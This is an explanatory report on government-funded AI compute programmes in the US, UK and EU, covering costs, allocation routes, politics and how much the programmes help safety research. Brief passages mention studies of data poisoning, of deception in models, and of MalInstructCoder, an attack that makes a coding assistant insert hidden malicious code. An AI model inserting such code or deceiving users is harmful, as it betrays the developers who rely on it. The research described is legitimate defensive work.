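# Public compute for AI research: NAIRR, Isambard-AI and the EU AI Factories

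## Why governments buy computing power for AI researchers

Public compute is computing power for AI that a government owns, funds or brokers, and distributes by criteria other than price. Researchers apply, reviewers judge the applications, and each successful project receives an allocation, a fixed amount of time on a machine. Since 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up a large public compute programme. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) brokers time on public machines and donated cloud services. The UK programme centres on Isambard-AI, a state-owned supercomputer. The EU co-funds the AI Factories, a network of supercomputer hubs.

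Governments have bought supercomputers for physicists and weather forecasters for decades. AI researchers face a new kind of competition because they need the same chips that the largest technology companies are buying by the hundred thousand, and few universities can keep up.

### Chips, hours and the cost of a training run

Developers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, and programmes award research time in GPU-hours. A new chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, so analysts compare whole fleets by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same combined peak speed. The research group Epoch AI cautions in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that real performance can differ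 from the peak.

The size of a training run is a count of single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A standard rule of thumb gives it:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

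By the rule, training a small model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, the training takes about 52 million GPU-seconds, or 14,600 GPU-hours. Sixty-four chips would finish in under ten days, and four chips would need five months. At an assumed price of three dollars per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $44,000.

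Training compute is harder to estimate for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, because the leading companies rarely disclose how much computing power a run uses. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, but it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. A rough guess can start from the number of chips a company has. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI gave a fifth of them to one run for 90 days, the run would use some 730 million GPU-hours, or about 10²⁷ FLOP. The fifth and the 90 days are assumptions, and the answer could be off by a factor of several in either direction, but it would still be tens of thousands of times the compute of the small run.

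### The gap between companies and universities

Private companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over those years, the total computing power of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year, while the private total grew 2.7-fold a year. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, based on Epoch AI's count of chip purchases. Buying has continued since then, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the previous year's amount.

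Three recent papers suggest that university AI researchers typically work with about four GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 conference papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and found a median of four GPUs per paper. The mean was 46, because a few projects used enormous clusters. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the hardware behind language-research papers by peak speed. The median for 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to the peak speed of four A100s, the chip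 before the H100. Both medians exclude papers that don't mention their hardware, including most of the foundation-model papers.

Commercial clouds rent out computing power that can meet the needs of leading-edge research, but *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls them "prohibitively expensive" for this purpose. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year.

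There is some evidence against making too much of the gap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in 2022, and they named talent as a limit on their projects more often than compute. The peer-reviewed version, *Resource Democratization*, covers more than 500 participants and reports broadly similar answers from academics and industry researchers. The survey predates most of the corporate build-out. Even a new survey would share its other weakness, because researchers choose projects that fit the machines they have, and someone who never planned to train a large model will not report a shortage of chips for it.

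Public computing power does not by itself close the gaps among universities. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the top tier of American research universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

### Does more computing power change what researchers publish?

Chen and colleagues looked for a link between hardware and influence in 13,921 papers from three leading language-research conferences between 2020 and 2025. They calculated a hardware figure for the 5,360 papers that reported both the GPU model and the number of chips. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84–90% of all reported capability but only 27–32% of citations. After adjustment for topic, year and other traits, a tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a rise of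 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. Adding hardware to the model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in rank, so the size of a cluster is a poor predictor of a paper's influence. The result is a correlation, and it is based on the largest set-up each paper reported, without data on how many hours it ran.

A much better test comes from an American programme called XSEDE, which shared out supercomputer time to scientists in every field until 2022. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, noticed that its procedure was close to an experiment. A committee first recommended how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Staff then cut the recommendations by formula to fit the supply. Two projects with the same recommendation could therefore receive different amounts of time depending on how busy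 the machines were that quarter, which had nothing to do with the projects' quality.

Across 711 projects, receiving ten percentage points more of the recommended computing time led to about 15% more papers. The extra time also moved researchers toward broader projects and topics that fewer colleagues were studying. Average citations did not change significantly, but the least-cited paper in each project received fewer citations.

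The effect is surprisingly large, since output rose faster than input. Perhaps many projects need a minimum amount of computing time before they produce anything, or perhaps the estimate is too high. The sample leaves out projects with no traceable paper and includes far more work in materials science and biophysics than in AI. Still, this is the strongest evidence that allocations cause research to happen, though it measures the effect of giving more time to people who already had some.

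The spread of early mainframes suggests where computing power helps research most. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) tracked the arrival of mainframe computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. They measured how calculation-heavy subjects changed relative to other subjects at the same university after a computer was installed, and compared this with universities that did not yet have one. After ten years, output in the calculation-heavy parts of the physical sciences had risen about 15% relative to the rest, and their papers drew about 22% more citations. The machines helped most where scientists already knew what they wanted to compute but could not do so. A funder choosing among AI projects might therefore ask whether a lack of machine time is what is holding each one back.

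### What governments hope to get

The textbook argument is that research is a public good. Anyone can use a published result, so whoever pays for the research captures only part of its value, and private funders spend too little on it. On this view, a programme succeeds if it produces research that would not otherwise exist. Counts of users or hours delivered cannot show this, because a machine can be full of projects that would have run elsewhere.

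A government may also buy computing power to build an AI industry at home. This is industrial policy, an attempt to change which industries a country has. The government gives start-ups computing time they could not afford, hoping that some will grow into substantial firms. The policy succeeds if those firms stay in the country and pay for their own computing once the free hours run out.

Independence from foreign suppliers is one reason to buy public computing power, but a European state that buys its own supercomputer achieves it only in part. The state gains control over who uses the machine and under which law, but still depends on imported chips. The chips in Epoch AI's ownership data come from four American companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) and one Chinese company, Huawei. The fair test of independence is whether researchers could continue their work if a foreign cloud provider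 cut them off or doubled its prices.

Governments also buy computing power so that AI can be scrutinised independently. Companies that sell models have an interest in favourable findings about them, and outsiders with enough computing power can check those findings. This scrutiny would succeed if it found faults that the developer had missed or kept quiet about, and led to a fix or a change in the rules. It might need only a small share of a machine's capacity.

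Projects serving these aims compete for the same computing time, so a start-up with a promising product and a doctoral student testing whether a chatbot deceives its users cannot both have priority. A government that has announced all four aims can also point to whichever is going well, which makes it hard to call any programme a failure.

### What safety research needs

Safety research covers work on making AI systems behave as intended, detecting when they do not, and measuring dangerous abilities. Public compute can help some types of this work much more than others.

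**Studying models that already exist.** Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Researchers can then examine its internal activity, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data) to see, for instance, how easily its safeguards can be removed. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a single H100 GPU, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Four GPUs are enough for much of this work. In the papers that Hao and colleagues collected, only projects that trained models from scratch reported significantly more GPUs than others. Papers on security reported somewhat fewer than average, though that difference could be chance.

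Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which is close enough for many safety questions, though the usual worry about this work is that they are out of date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Models with equal scores can still behave differently because their makers trained them differently, so a finding about Kimi may not hold for Claude or GPT.

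Model size is becoming the bigger obstacle. Raschka's catalogue lists Ergo as a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill the memory of 28 H100s. Compressing them would reduce that number, but a researcher with four chips is still limited to smaller and older models. Brief access to a few dozen GPUs would fix this, and a public machine can easily provide it.

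Some research requires training models from scratch. To find out whether a model picks up a bad habit from particular documents in its training data, for example, a researcher has to train several models that differ only in those documents. Downloaded models are a poor substitute because their makers seldom reveal what data they used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with a full data recipe. A few groups do publish their data and code along with the weights, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo and Marin among these releases. Outsiders can use them to trace a behaviour back to the data, but only for the training choices their makers happened to make.

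Comparing three data mixtures, with three runs of each to separate real effects from luck, takes nine training runs. With 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, these take about 3,750 GPU-hours, or 39 days on four chips. With the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, they take about 131,000 GPU-hours, or more than three and a half years on the same four chips. No graduate student will start that experiment, but a national machine with a few thousand GPUs could finish it in days. Public compute makes the most difference for this kind of safety work. Mozilla describes a larger precedent, in which a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

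Some research requires access to a company's unreleased models, internal monitoring tools or training records. Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Computing power does not give outside researchers this access. They need a contract with the company or a legal right to inspect, so a government that wants this research done has to negotiate or legislate for it.

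Companies and non-profits also supply computing resources to researchers. *After the Award* (2026), on academic access to advanced AI, cites researcher access programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Google cloud credits that Stanford distributes. Among the non-profits, the Center for AI Safety in the United States has run a GPU cluster for outside safety researchers, and EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, has offered its machines to people working on alignment. Company credits suit research that only needs to query a finished model, but they are less suitable for independent scrutiny because the company being examined decides who gets them and can stop providing them.

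A more basic objection is that public compute also speeds up capability research, the work of making AI more powerful. The GPU-hours that train a model for a study of deception could instead train a better product, and most applicants to a general programme are not working on safety. The common reply is that public machines are too small to do much to advance the most capable AI. A machine of 5,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

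That reply holds for work that depends on the amount of computing power, but less well for new ideas. Nearly half of the foundation-model papers sampled by Hao and colleagues were chiefly about new algorithms, and a company can run a published algorithm on a fleet of chips hundreds of times larger. Companies can use safety results in the same way. Training on human feedback, for example, grew partly out of safety research and then helped make chatbots saleable.

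A better answer is that capability teams at large companies will get their chips whatever governments do, whereas an outside researcher who wants to do those nine training runs probably won't get the chips without public support. Hours that a programme reserves for safety projects therefore add much more to safety than to capability. The objection still mostly applies to hours awarded on general merit or commercial promise, which don't favour safety in this way.

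## The United States: the National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, runs NAIRR as a broker between researchers who need computing time and the agencies and companies willing to supply some. NAIRR owns no computers, which made it cheap and quick to start but means it can only pass on what others choose to provide.

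### From task force to operations center

In 2020 Congress told NSF and the White House science office to find out whether a national AI resource was feasible. They appointed a task force from government, universities and private organisations. Its final report, published in January 2023, recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion over six years, according to the American Institute of Physics (NAIRR Task Force, 2023). NSF launched a two-year pilot in January 2024 without that money, using existing agency budgets and donations in kind.

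The first 35 projects got their computing time in May 2024. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists 27 on NSF-funded university machines and eight on the department's own systems, including the Summit supercomputer in Tennessee. By the pilot's second anniversary, NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

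The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden, and the Trump administration continued it as part of its AI Action Plan. It was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF had already invited bids for a permanent operator. In September 2026, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by then.

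The new NAIRR Operations Center receives $35 million over five years to run the application portal, coordinate the suppliers, and train and support users. That $7 million a year covers staff and software but not chips. Utah's new state-wide AI supercomputer gives an idea of what chips would cost. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a five-year, $50 million partnership for the machine, which has 264 GPUs.

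### How a project gets machine time

Applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most of the machines are open to non-citizens. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application process. Applicants can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time of year, explaining the scientific goal and how they calculated the hours requested. At least two reviewers judge each proposal in a monthly round, considering whether it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether the project needs NAIRR.

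A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches the successful proposals to machines. It can reduce a project's hours or move it to different hardware. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants have twelve months to use their computing time and must make their results public.

Three months is a short wait for research funding, but open-weight models can change a lot in that time. If a safety researcher applies to study the best open model, a better one may replace it before the work starts.

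*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows applicants what a good request looks like. One sample request is for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips, for about 200 training runs. The total is scaled up from the measured compute use of a single run. Another is for about $16,000 of access to an OpenAI model over a year. The nine-run experiment on training data described earlier would need 131,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the GPU time in the first sample request.

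Proposals often fail because the team can't show that it has worked at a similar scale before. This favours researchers who already have good machines, the same people who use most of the older national computing resources. To address this, NSF offers start-up allocations, which give newcomers up to three months on one machine to run tests and gather the numbers for a full request. Reviewers decide on start-up requests within two weeks.

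Applicants have a good chance of approval. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. Some of the remaining requests may still have been under review. By contrast, Allen and Taufer report that only 19% of applications for NSF's ordinary research grants succeeded in fiscal 2025.

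Researchers who win an award may not be able to use it. *After the Award* examined the public terms of ten academic AI access programmes, including NAIRR, and found that eight or nine left it unclear whether a winner could start work without further permission from their university. The paper also followed one award, from a company's programme, at an American university that required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after the researcher asked for permission, the university had sent only an automatic receipt. NAIRR's figure of 900 teams and educators may therefore include some who got little use out of their awards.

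Start-ups have less to gain from NAIRR, which so far looks much more like science funding than industrial policy. Commercial applicants can be eligible, but the duty to publish suits a university better than a firm with a product to protect. Under the pilot's first call, researchers who expected to produce commercial intellectual property had to make separate arrangements with the computing centres. NSF now promises "practical pathways" for start-ups and small businesses in the permanent programme.

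### How much computing there is

CSET estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first machines had a combined peak speed equal to about 5,000 H100s. Summit supplied 87.5% of that and was due to close that October, which would leave the equivalent of roughly 600. Most of the machines also had other users, so CSET used the hours that projects had actually received to estimate their compute, which came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if every chip ran at its peak. At a more realistic 40% of peak, this is enough for about 60 training runs like the 7-billion-parameter example in the previous section. That is a useful amount for universities, but the total would not have been enough to train GPT-4, a model from 2023.

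Newer machines have since made up part of the loss. The federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 had 1,360 H100-class chips, about 870 A100s and some older chips. Together, these systems have about 0.1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and AI researchers still share them with other scientists.

Companies and non-profits supply the rest. NSF's list of pledges runs from cloud credits to training workshops, and these are some of the larger or more specific ones:

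| Contributor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud |
| Voltage Park | One million H100 GPU-hours |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours towards a foundation model for science |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
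| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers on climate-related projects |

Voltage Park, a cloud company, donated one million GPU-hours, which NSF said would boost fields from engineering to health. The gift equals about 114 GPUs running for a year and is worth $3 million at the price of three dollars per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The cloud time from Nvidia and Microsoft has a stated value of $44 million, which is what OpenAI spends on computing in about eight hours at its 2026 rate.

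These donations matter more to recipients than such comparisons suggest. Voltage Park's donation alone could cover seven projects the size of the nine-run experiment. But donations run out. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warned applicants that resources might leave the pilot as projects claimed them. Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud were all "on pause" in September 2025 and still were in January 2026.

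### Money, law and the Genesis Mission

NAIRR has never had the secure funding that the task force wanted. In mid-2025 it was still neither fully authorised by law nor fully funded, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). Bills to establish it in law include S. 4441 in the Senate and H.R. 2385 in the House. The House bill, as introduced, provides for a steering subcommittee whose membership the White House science director would review every year. Such a law would make NAIRR harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve its funding.

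For now NAIRR depends on the rest of NSF's budget, which the administration has proposed cutting for 2027. The operations centre can match researchers to machines only while those machines have funding. The largest planned addition is NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which should open in fiscal 2027 with total funding of about $457 million. The Texas centre's director expects it to provide the computing that NAIRR users need for their largest projects. The NSF award that funds ACCESS, the older programme that allocates many of the same university machines, ends in 2027.

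The Energy Department has more money to offer through the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In March 2026 the department opened a call under the initiative for AI research in science, worth $293 million, more than eight times the operations center's entire award. Applicants had about six weeks to meet the first deadline, and Allen and Taufer point out that this favours universities with established teams and many administrative staff.

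So far, NAIRR and Genesis are linked mostly by a shared purpose. The operations center's deputy director told Bruch that NAIRR supports the mission by giving the wider research community access to computing, data and training. That may help protect NAIRR politically. Researchers would benefit more if the Energy Department supplied a successor to Summit, because the department's only entries on the January 2026 list were experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

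### Does NAIRR strengthen its own suppliers?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research groups, objected in 2021 that a national resource built on commercial clouds would entrench the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. Free credits bring researchers onto a company's platform, where they write code and store data that are hard to move. Students learn the same tools and keep using them at work. Once the credits run out, the university must either pay the commercial price or start again elsewhere.

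NAIRR's procedures give this argument some support. Suppliers have seats on the committee that matches projects to machines, so a company can help decide which research runs on its hardware. Some also offer "deep partnerships", in which they work closely with selected projects. A researcher investigating the harms of a company's products might reasonably not want the company to see the proposal. NAIRR lets applicants who want only government-funded machines hide their proposals from the other suppliers.

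NSF replies that the partnership provides a much richer set of tools than public money alone could. Researchers can't study a closed model without its maker's cooperation, and the pilot has also given them access to unusual chips from smaller companies such as Cerebras and Groq. The donors also don't control the whole programme. As of March 2025, 266 projects were using agency-supported resources and 172 were using industry-supported ones, and some were using both.

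The worry about market power seems overstated, because NAIRR is too small to shift the cloud market much. Nvidia made every GPU on the list of federally supported machines, but a government that bought its own supercomputer, as Britain has, could easily end up with the same supplier. The worry about dependence is better founded, because three of the largest cloud suppliers had stopped taking new NAIRR projects by late 2025 and NSF could not make them resume. Publicly owned machines would at least keep running for as long as the government paid for them.

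### Safety research on NAIRR

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", with examples such as testing AI systems, interpreting learned models and ensuring that they meet safety guarantees. Reviewers could consider other subjects "secondarily", so the first 35 projects ranged from language model safety to mapping permafrost and identifying farm pests.

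That priority has since faded. A later list of focus areas, in Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, still included "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", alongside cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing. By September 2025 the list no longer used the word "safety". None of the six current areas is reserved for safety work. The closest covers AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust", so a project can fit it without having much to do with safety.

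Past NSF funding allows a rough guess at how many projects concern safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* sampled NSF grants from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that 10–15% of the agency's AI funding went to trustworthy AI, a category that also includes privacy and fairness. If the same share held for the 800-odd research projects that NSF counted in September 2026, 80 to 120 would qualify, and fewer would concern safety in the narrower sense. The University of Utah's eight NAIRR allocations include one on detecting misalignment in language models and another on whether compressing a model makes it less accurate, less robust or more biased.

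Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR machines to build MalInstructCoder, which tests whether an attacker can manipulate a coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output looks normal, and found that this was possible. The finding has become more important as companies let AI write more of their software, and a company selling a coding assistant has little reason to look for this weakness.

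The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, could help many more safety researchers at once. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared hardware. A researcher writes a short program to record or change what happens in a chosen part of a model, and the Fabric runs it while the model processes a prompt. For example, a researcher who suspects that a pattern of internal activity is involved in deception can suppress it and see whether the model's answers change. This experiment would be impossible on an ordinary commercial service, which returns only the answers.

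NSF wants the Fabric to handle trillion-parameter models, which are too large for most academic groups to run themselves. Sharing one running copy is also much more efficient than giving each group its own chips, since many of these experiments take only seconds of computing. The Fabric runs on DeltaAI, an Illinois supercomputer with 456 H100-class chips. A single trillion-parameter model would take up at least two dozen of them, or 5–6% of the machine.

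The Fabric is a separate NSF investment that uses NAIRR resources, so NAIRR deserves only part of the credit for it. The Fabric can't help with experiments that require training new models from scratch. Researchers who want to run those experiments still have to win an ordinary allocation, competing with projects on cancer, crops and every other subject NAIRR supports.

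## The United Kingdom: Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource

The British government paid for its own machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, whereas NAIRR allocates time on other organisations' computers. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100 GPU with a CPU. That is four times as many H100-class chips as all the federally supported NAIRR systems had in January 2026. A single project can use thousands of Isambard-AI's chips at once.

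Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, runs the competitions for time on AIRR machines. Britain previously had little computing to offer AI researchers. In *Going fast*, Gilham (2024) counted 27 times as many CPU-only nodes as GPU nodes on the country's existing academic supercomputers.

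### A supercomputer in shipping containers

The government confirmed the funding in late 2023 and launched the full machine in July 2025. Supercomputers of this size usually take three to five years, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Bristol saved time by housing the computers in a modular data centre instead of a conventional building. The data centre looks like four large shipping containers joined together, with liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. The team also installed a trial system of 168 chips in early 2024, so it could set up the software and bring in early users while contractors prepared the main site.

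The full machine still arrived about ten months late, when the H100 design was three years old. The grant terms, in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4*, had set a deadline of 30 September 2024.

Isambard-AI cost £225 million. Its director puts the price of each chip at around £25,000, so the chips alone would account for some £136 million. Running all of them for a year gives:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours

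The grant covers five years of operation as well as the hardware. If £225 million is the total cost, an hour on one chip costs about 94p at full use, and somewhat more in practice because no machine is always busy. Gilham argued for buying by comparing the machine with Amazon's list price, which came to $578 million a year for the main system. That comparison is too generous to buying. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, renting the same capacity would cost $143 million a year, though the purchase would still pay for itself in two to three years of heavy use.

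### Twenty times more by 2030

Dawn, AIRR's other machine, was at the University of Cambridge and had about 1,000 Intel chips. It supported more than 350 projects before a new computer, Zenith, replaced it in 2026, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. The government spent £36 million on the upgrade, which the University of Cambridge expected to raise AIRR's capacity there sixfold by spring 2026.

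The wider plan is to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, but progress has been slow. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), gave the same chip counts for both machines in April 2026 as at the launch nine months earlier. Zenith adds less than its sixfold figure suggests because that figure is relative to Dawn, which was small. insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA 'Isambard-AI' Supercomputer Launched in UK* put the combined peak of the two original machines at 23 "AI exaflops", a measure of low-precision arithmetic, and Isambard-AI accounts for about 21 of those. Multiplying Dawn's two by six brings the total to about 33, less than one and a half times the original 23.

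Even if the government delivers the whole plan, it will not catch up with the companies. The planned twentyfold growth over five years is 1.8-fold a year, no faster than public machines were already growing worldwide. If private capacity keeps growing 2.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, it will increase more than 140-fold in the same time.

### The plans that Labour shelved and then replaced

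In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that £800 million of this was for an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for expanding AIRR. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on housing for the supercomputer.

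Ministers argued that the Edinburgh project had no funding to cut. Clark (2024), in *ICT*, told Parliament that the previous government had announced it in the March 2023 Budget without allocating new money. The Conservatives replied that the department had been on course to underspend that year. That reply is weak because one year's underspend cannot pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run. UKRI described the project as "paused, not cancelled".

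UKRI turned out to be right. In January 2025 the government announced the twentyfold expansion, and later committed £1 billion to it. By April 2026 the plan had grown to as much as £2 billion for public computing up to 2030, more than the promise that Labour scrapped. It includes a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

None of this affected Isambard-AI. Its builders had finished procurement in autumn 2023 and the trial system was already running. In September 2024, Vallance (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, confirmed that the government would bring the Bristol and Cambridge machines online. State ownership therefore protected the existing computer but not the planned ones. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, called for a long-term plan that would outlast changes of government. Such a plan will be needed again soon,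 because Bristol's grant ends in December 2029, with an option for one more year, and a general election is due before then.

State ownership also carries a risk for users, because UKRI and DSIT reserve the right to pause anyone's access when urgent national projects need the machine.

### Who gets time

There are four main ways to get an allocation. UKRI runs three, described in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, and the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI start-ups, runs the fourth. The last column compares each award with the 14,600 GPU-hours needed to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

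| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours per award | Example training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 over three months | 0.7 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK firms | Up to 20,000 over three months | 1.4 |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers working in priority fields | 50,000 to 1,400,000 over six or twelve months | 3 to 96 |
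| Sovereign AI Unit | Start-ups that the unit backs | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 68 |

A Gateway award is enough to run four or five chips continuously for three months, which is about as many chips as a typical academic AI researcher already has. But researchers can use the hours all at once, for example on 100 chips for four days, which lets them work with models too large for four chips.

The largest Open Access award is worth $4.2 million at $3 per GPU-hour and uses about 3% of the machine's yearly capacity. That is enough compute to do the nine-run experiment on training data ten times. But a frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about seven years, and the OpenAI-sized run estimated earlier would take about fifteen.

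For the 2026 Open Access call, which closed in July, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* required applicants to review up to five of one another's proposals each. UKRI rejected anyone who didn't submit their reviews. It sorted proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery to choose among those of similar merit. This unusual process is quick and doesn't require reviewers to make fine distinctions between them. Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and explain why their research depended on more GPU access, so newcomers faced much the same disadvantage as they do at NAIRR.

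In its first year, Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, and every call was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. At full use, the machine would provide an average of about 48,000 GPU-hours per project, enough for three of the example training runs. The projects include language models that handle Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, and cameras that spot early signs of illness in dairy cows.

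### From open research towards national industry

The official purpose of the machine has changed since 2023. The original grant was for research on reducing the risks of frontier AI, "particularly AI safety", and for research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies. By June 2025 the UK government was asking for work on fundamental AI, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security in its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The 2026 Open Access call listed six fields: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The Gateway route, which has the smallest awards, now also refers to the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, from advanced manufacturing to financial services, according to UKRI.

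The Sovereign AI Unit goes furthest towards industrial policy. It has £500 million and works like a venture capital fund, but also offers companies computing time, fast visas and help selling to the government. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, the unit's first equity investment was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company. Six other start-ups received computing time, including Cosine, which makes a coding assistant, and Prima Mente, which uses AI to study brain disease. If each of the six used a million GPU-hours within a year, together they would use about 13% of Isambard-AI's capacity for that year.

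That is a substantial share for six companies, but universities still receive computing time. The unit's June 2025 call was open only to research groups in universities and public bodies. *Design Space of Self-Consistent Electrostatic Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a materials-science paper with authors at Cambridge, acknowledges Sovereign AI for time on Isambard-AI. The government has moved from supporting research in general towards supporting research it expects to help growth, much of which still happens in universities. The number of projects is a poor measure of how far this change has gone, because one award can be 140 times the size of another. A count of hours by type of user would show it.

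### What the AI Security Institute was promised

Safety was the first reason the government gave for building the machine. In November 2023, as Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team studying the most advanced models, "priority access" to it. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) repeated the promise. Neither announcement specified how many hours the team would get. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

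AISI has used its access and shared some of it with outside researchers. The evidence is mostly in the acknowledgements of research papers. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* records that Bristol's director and DSIT's head of public compute both picked out two AISI projects when they looked back on the first year, one on corrupted training data and the other on how that data portrays AI.

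### Does reading about bad AI make a model worse?

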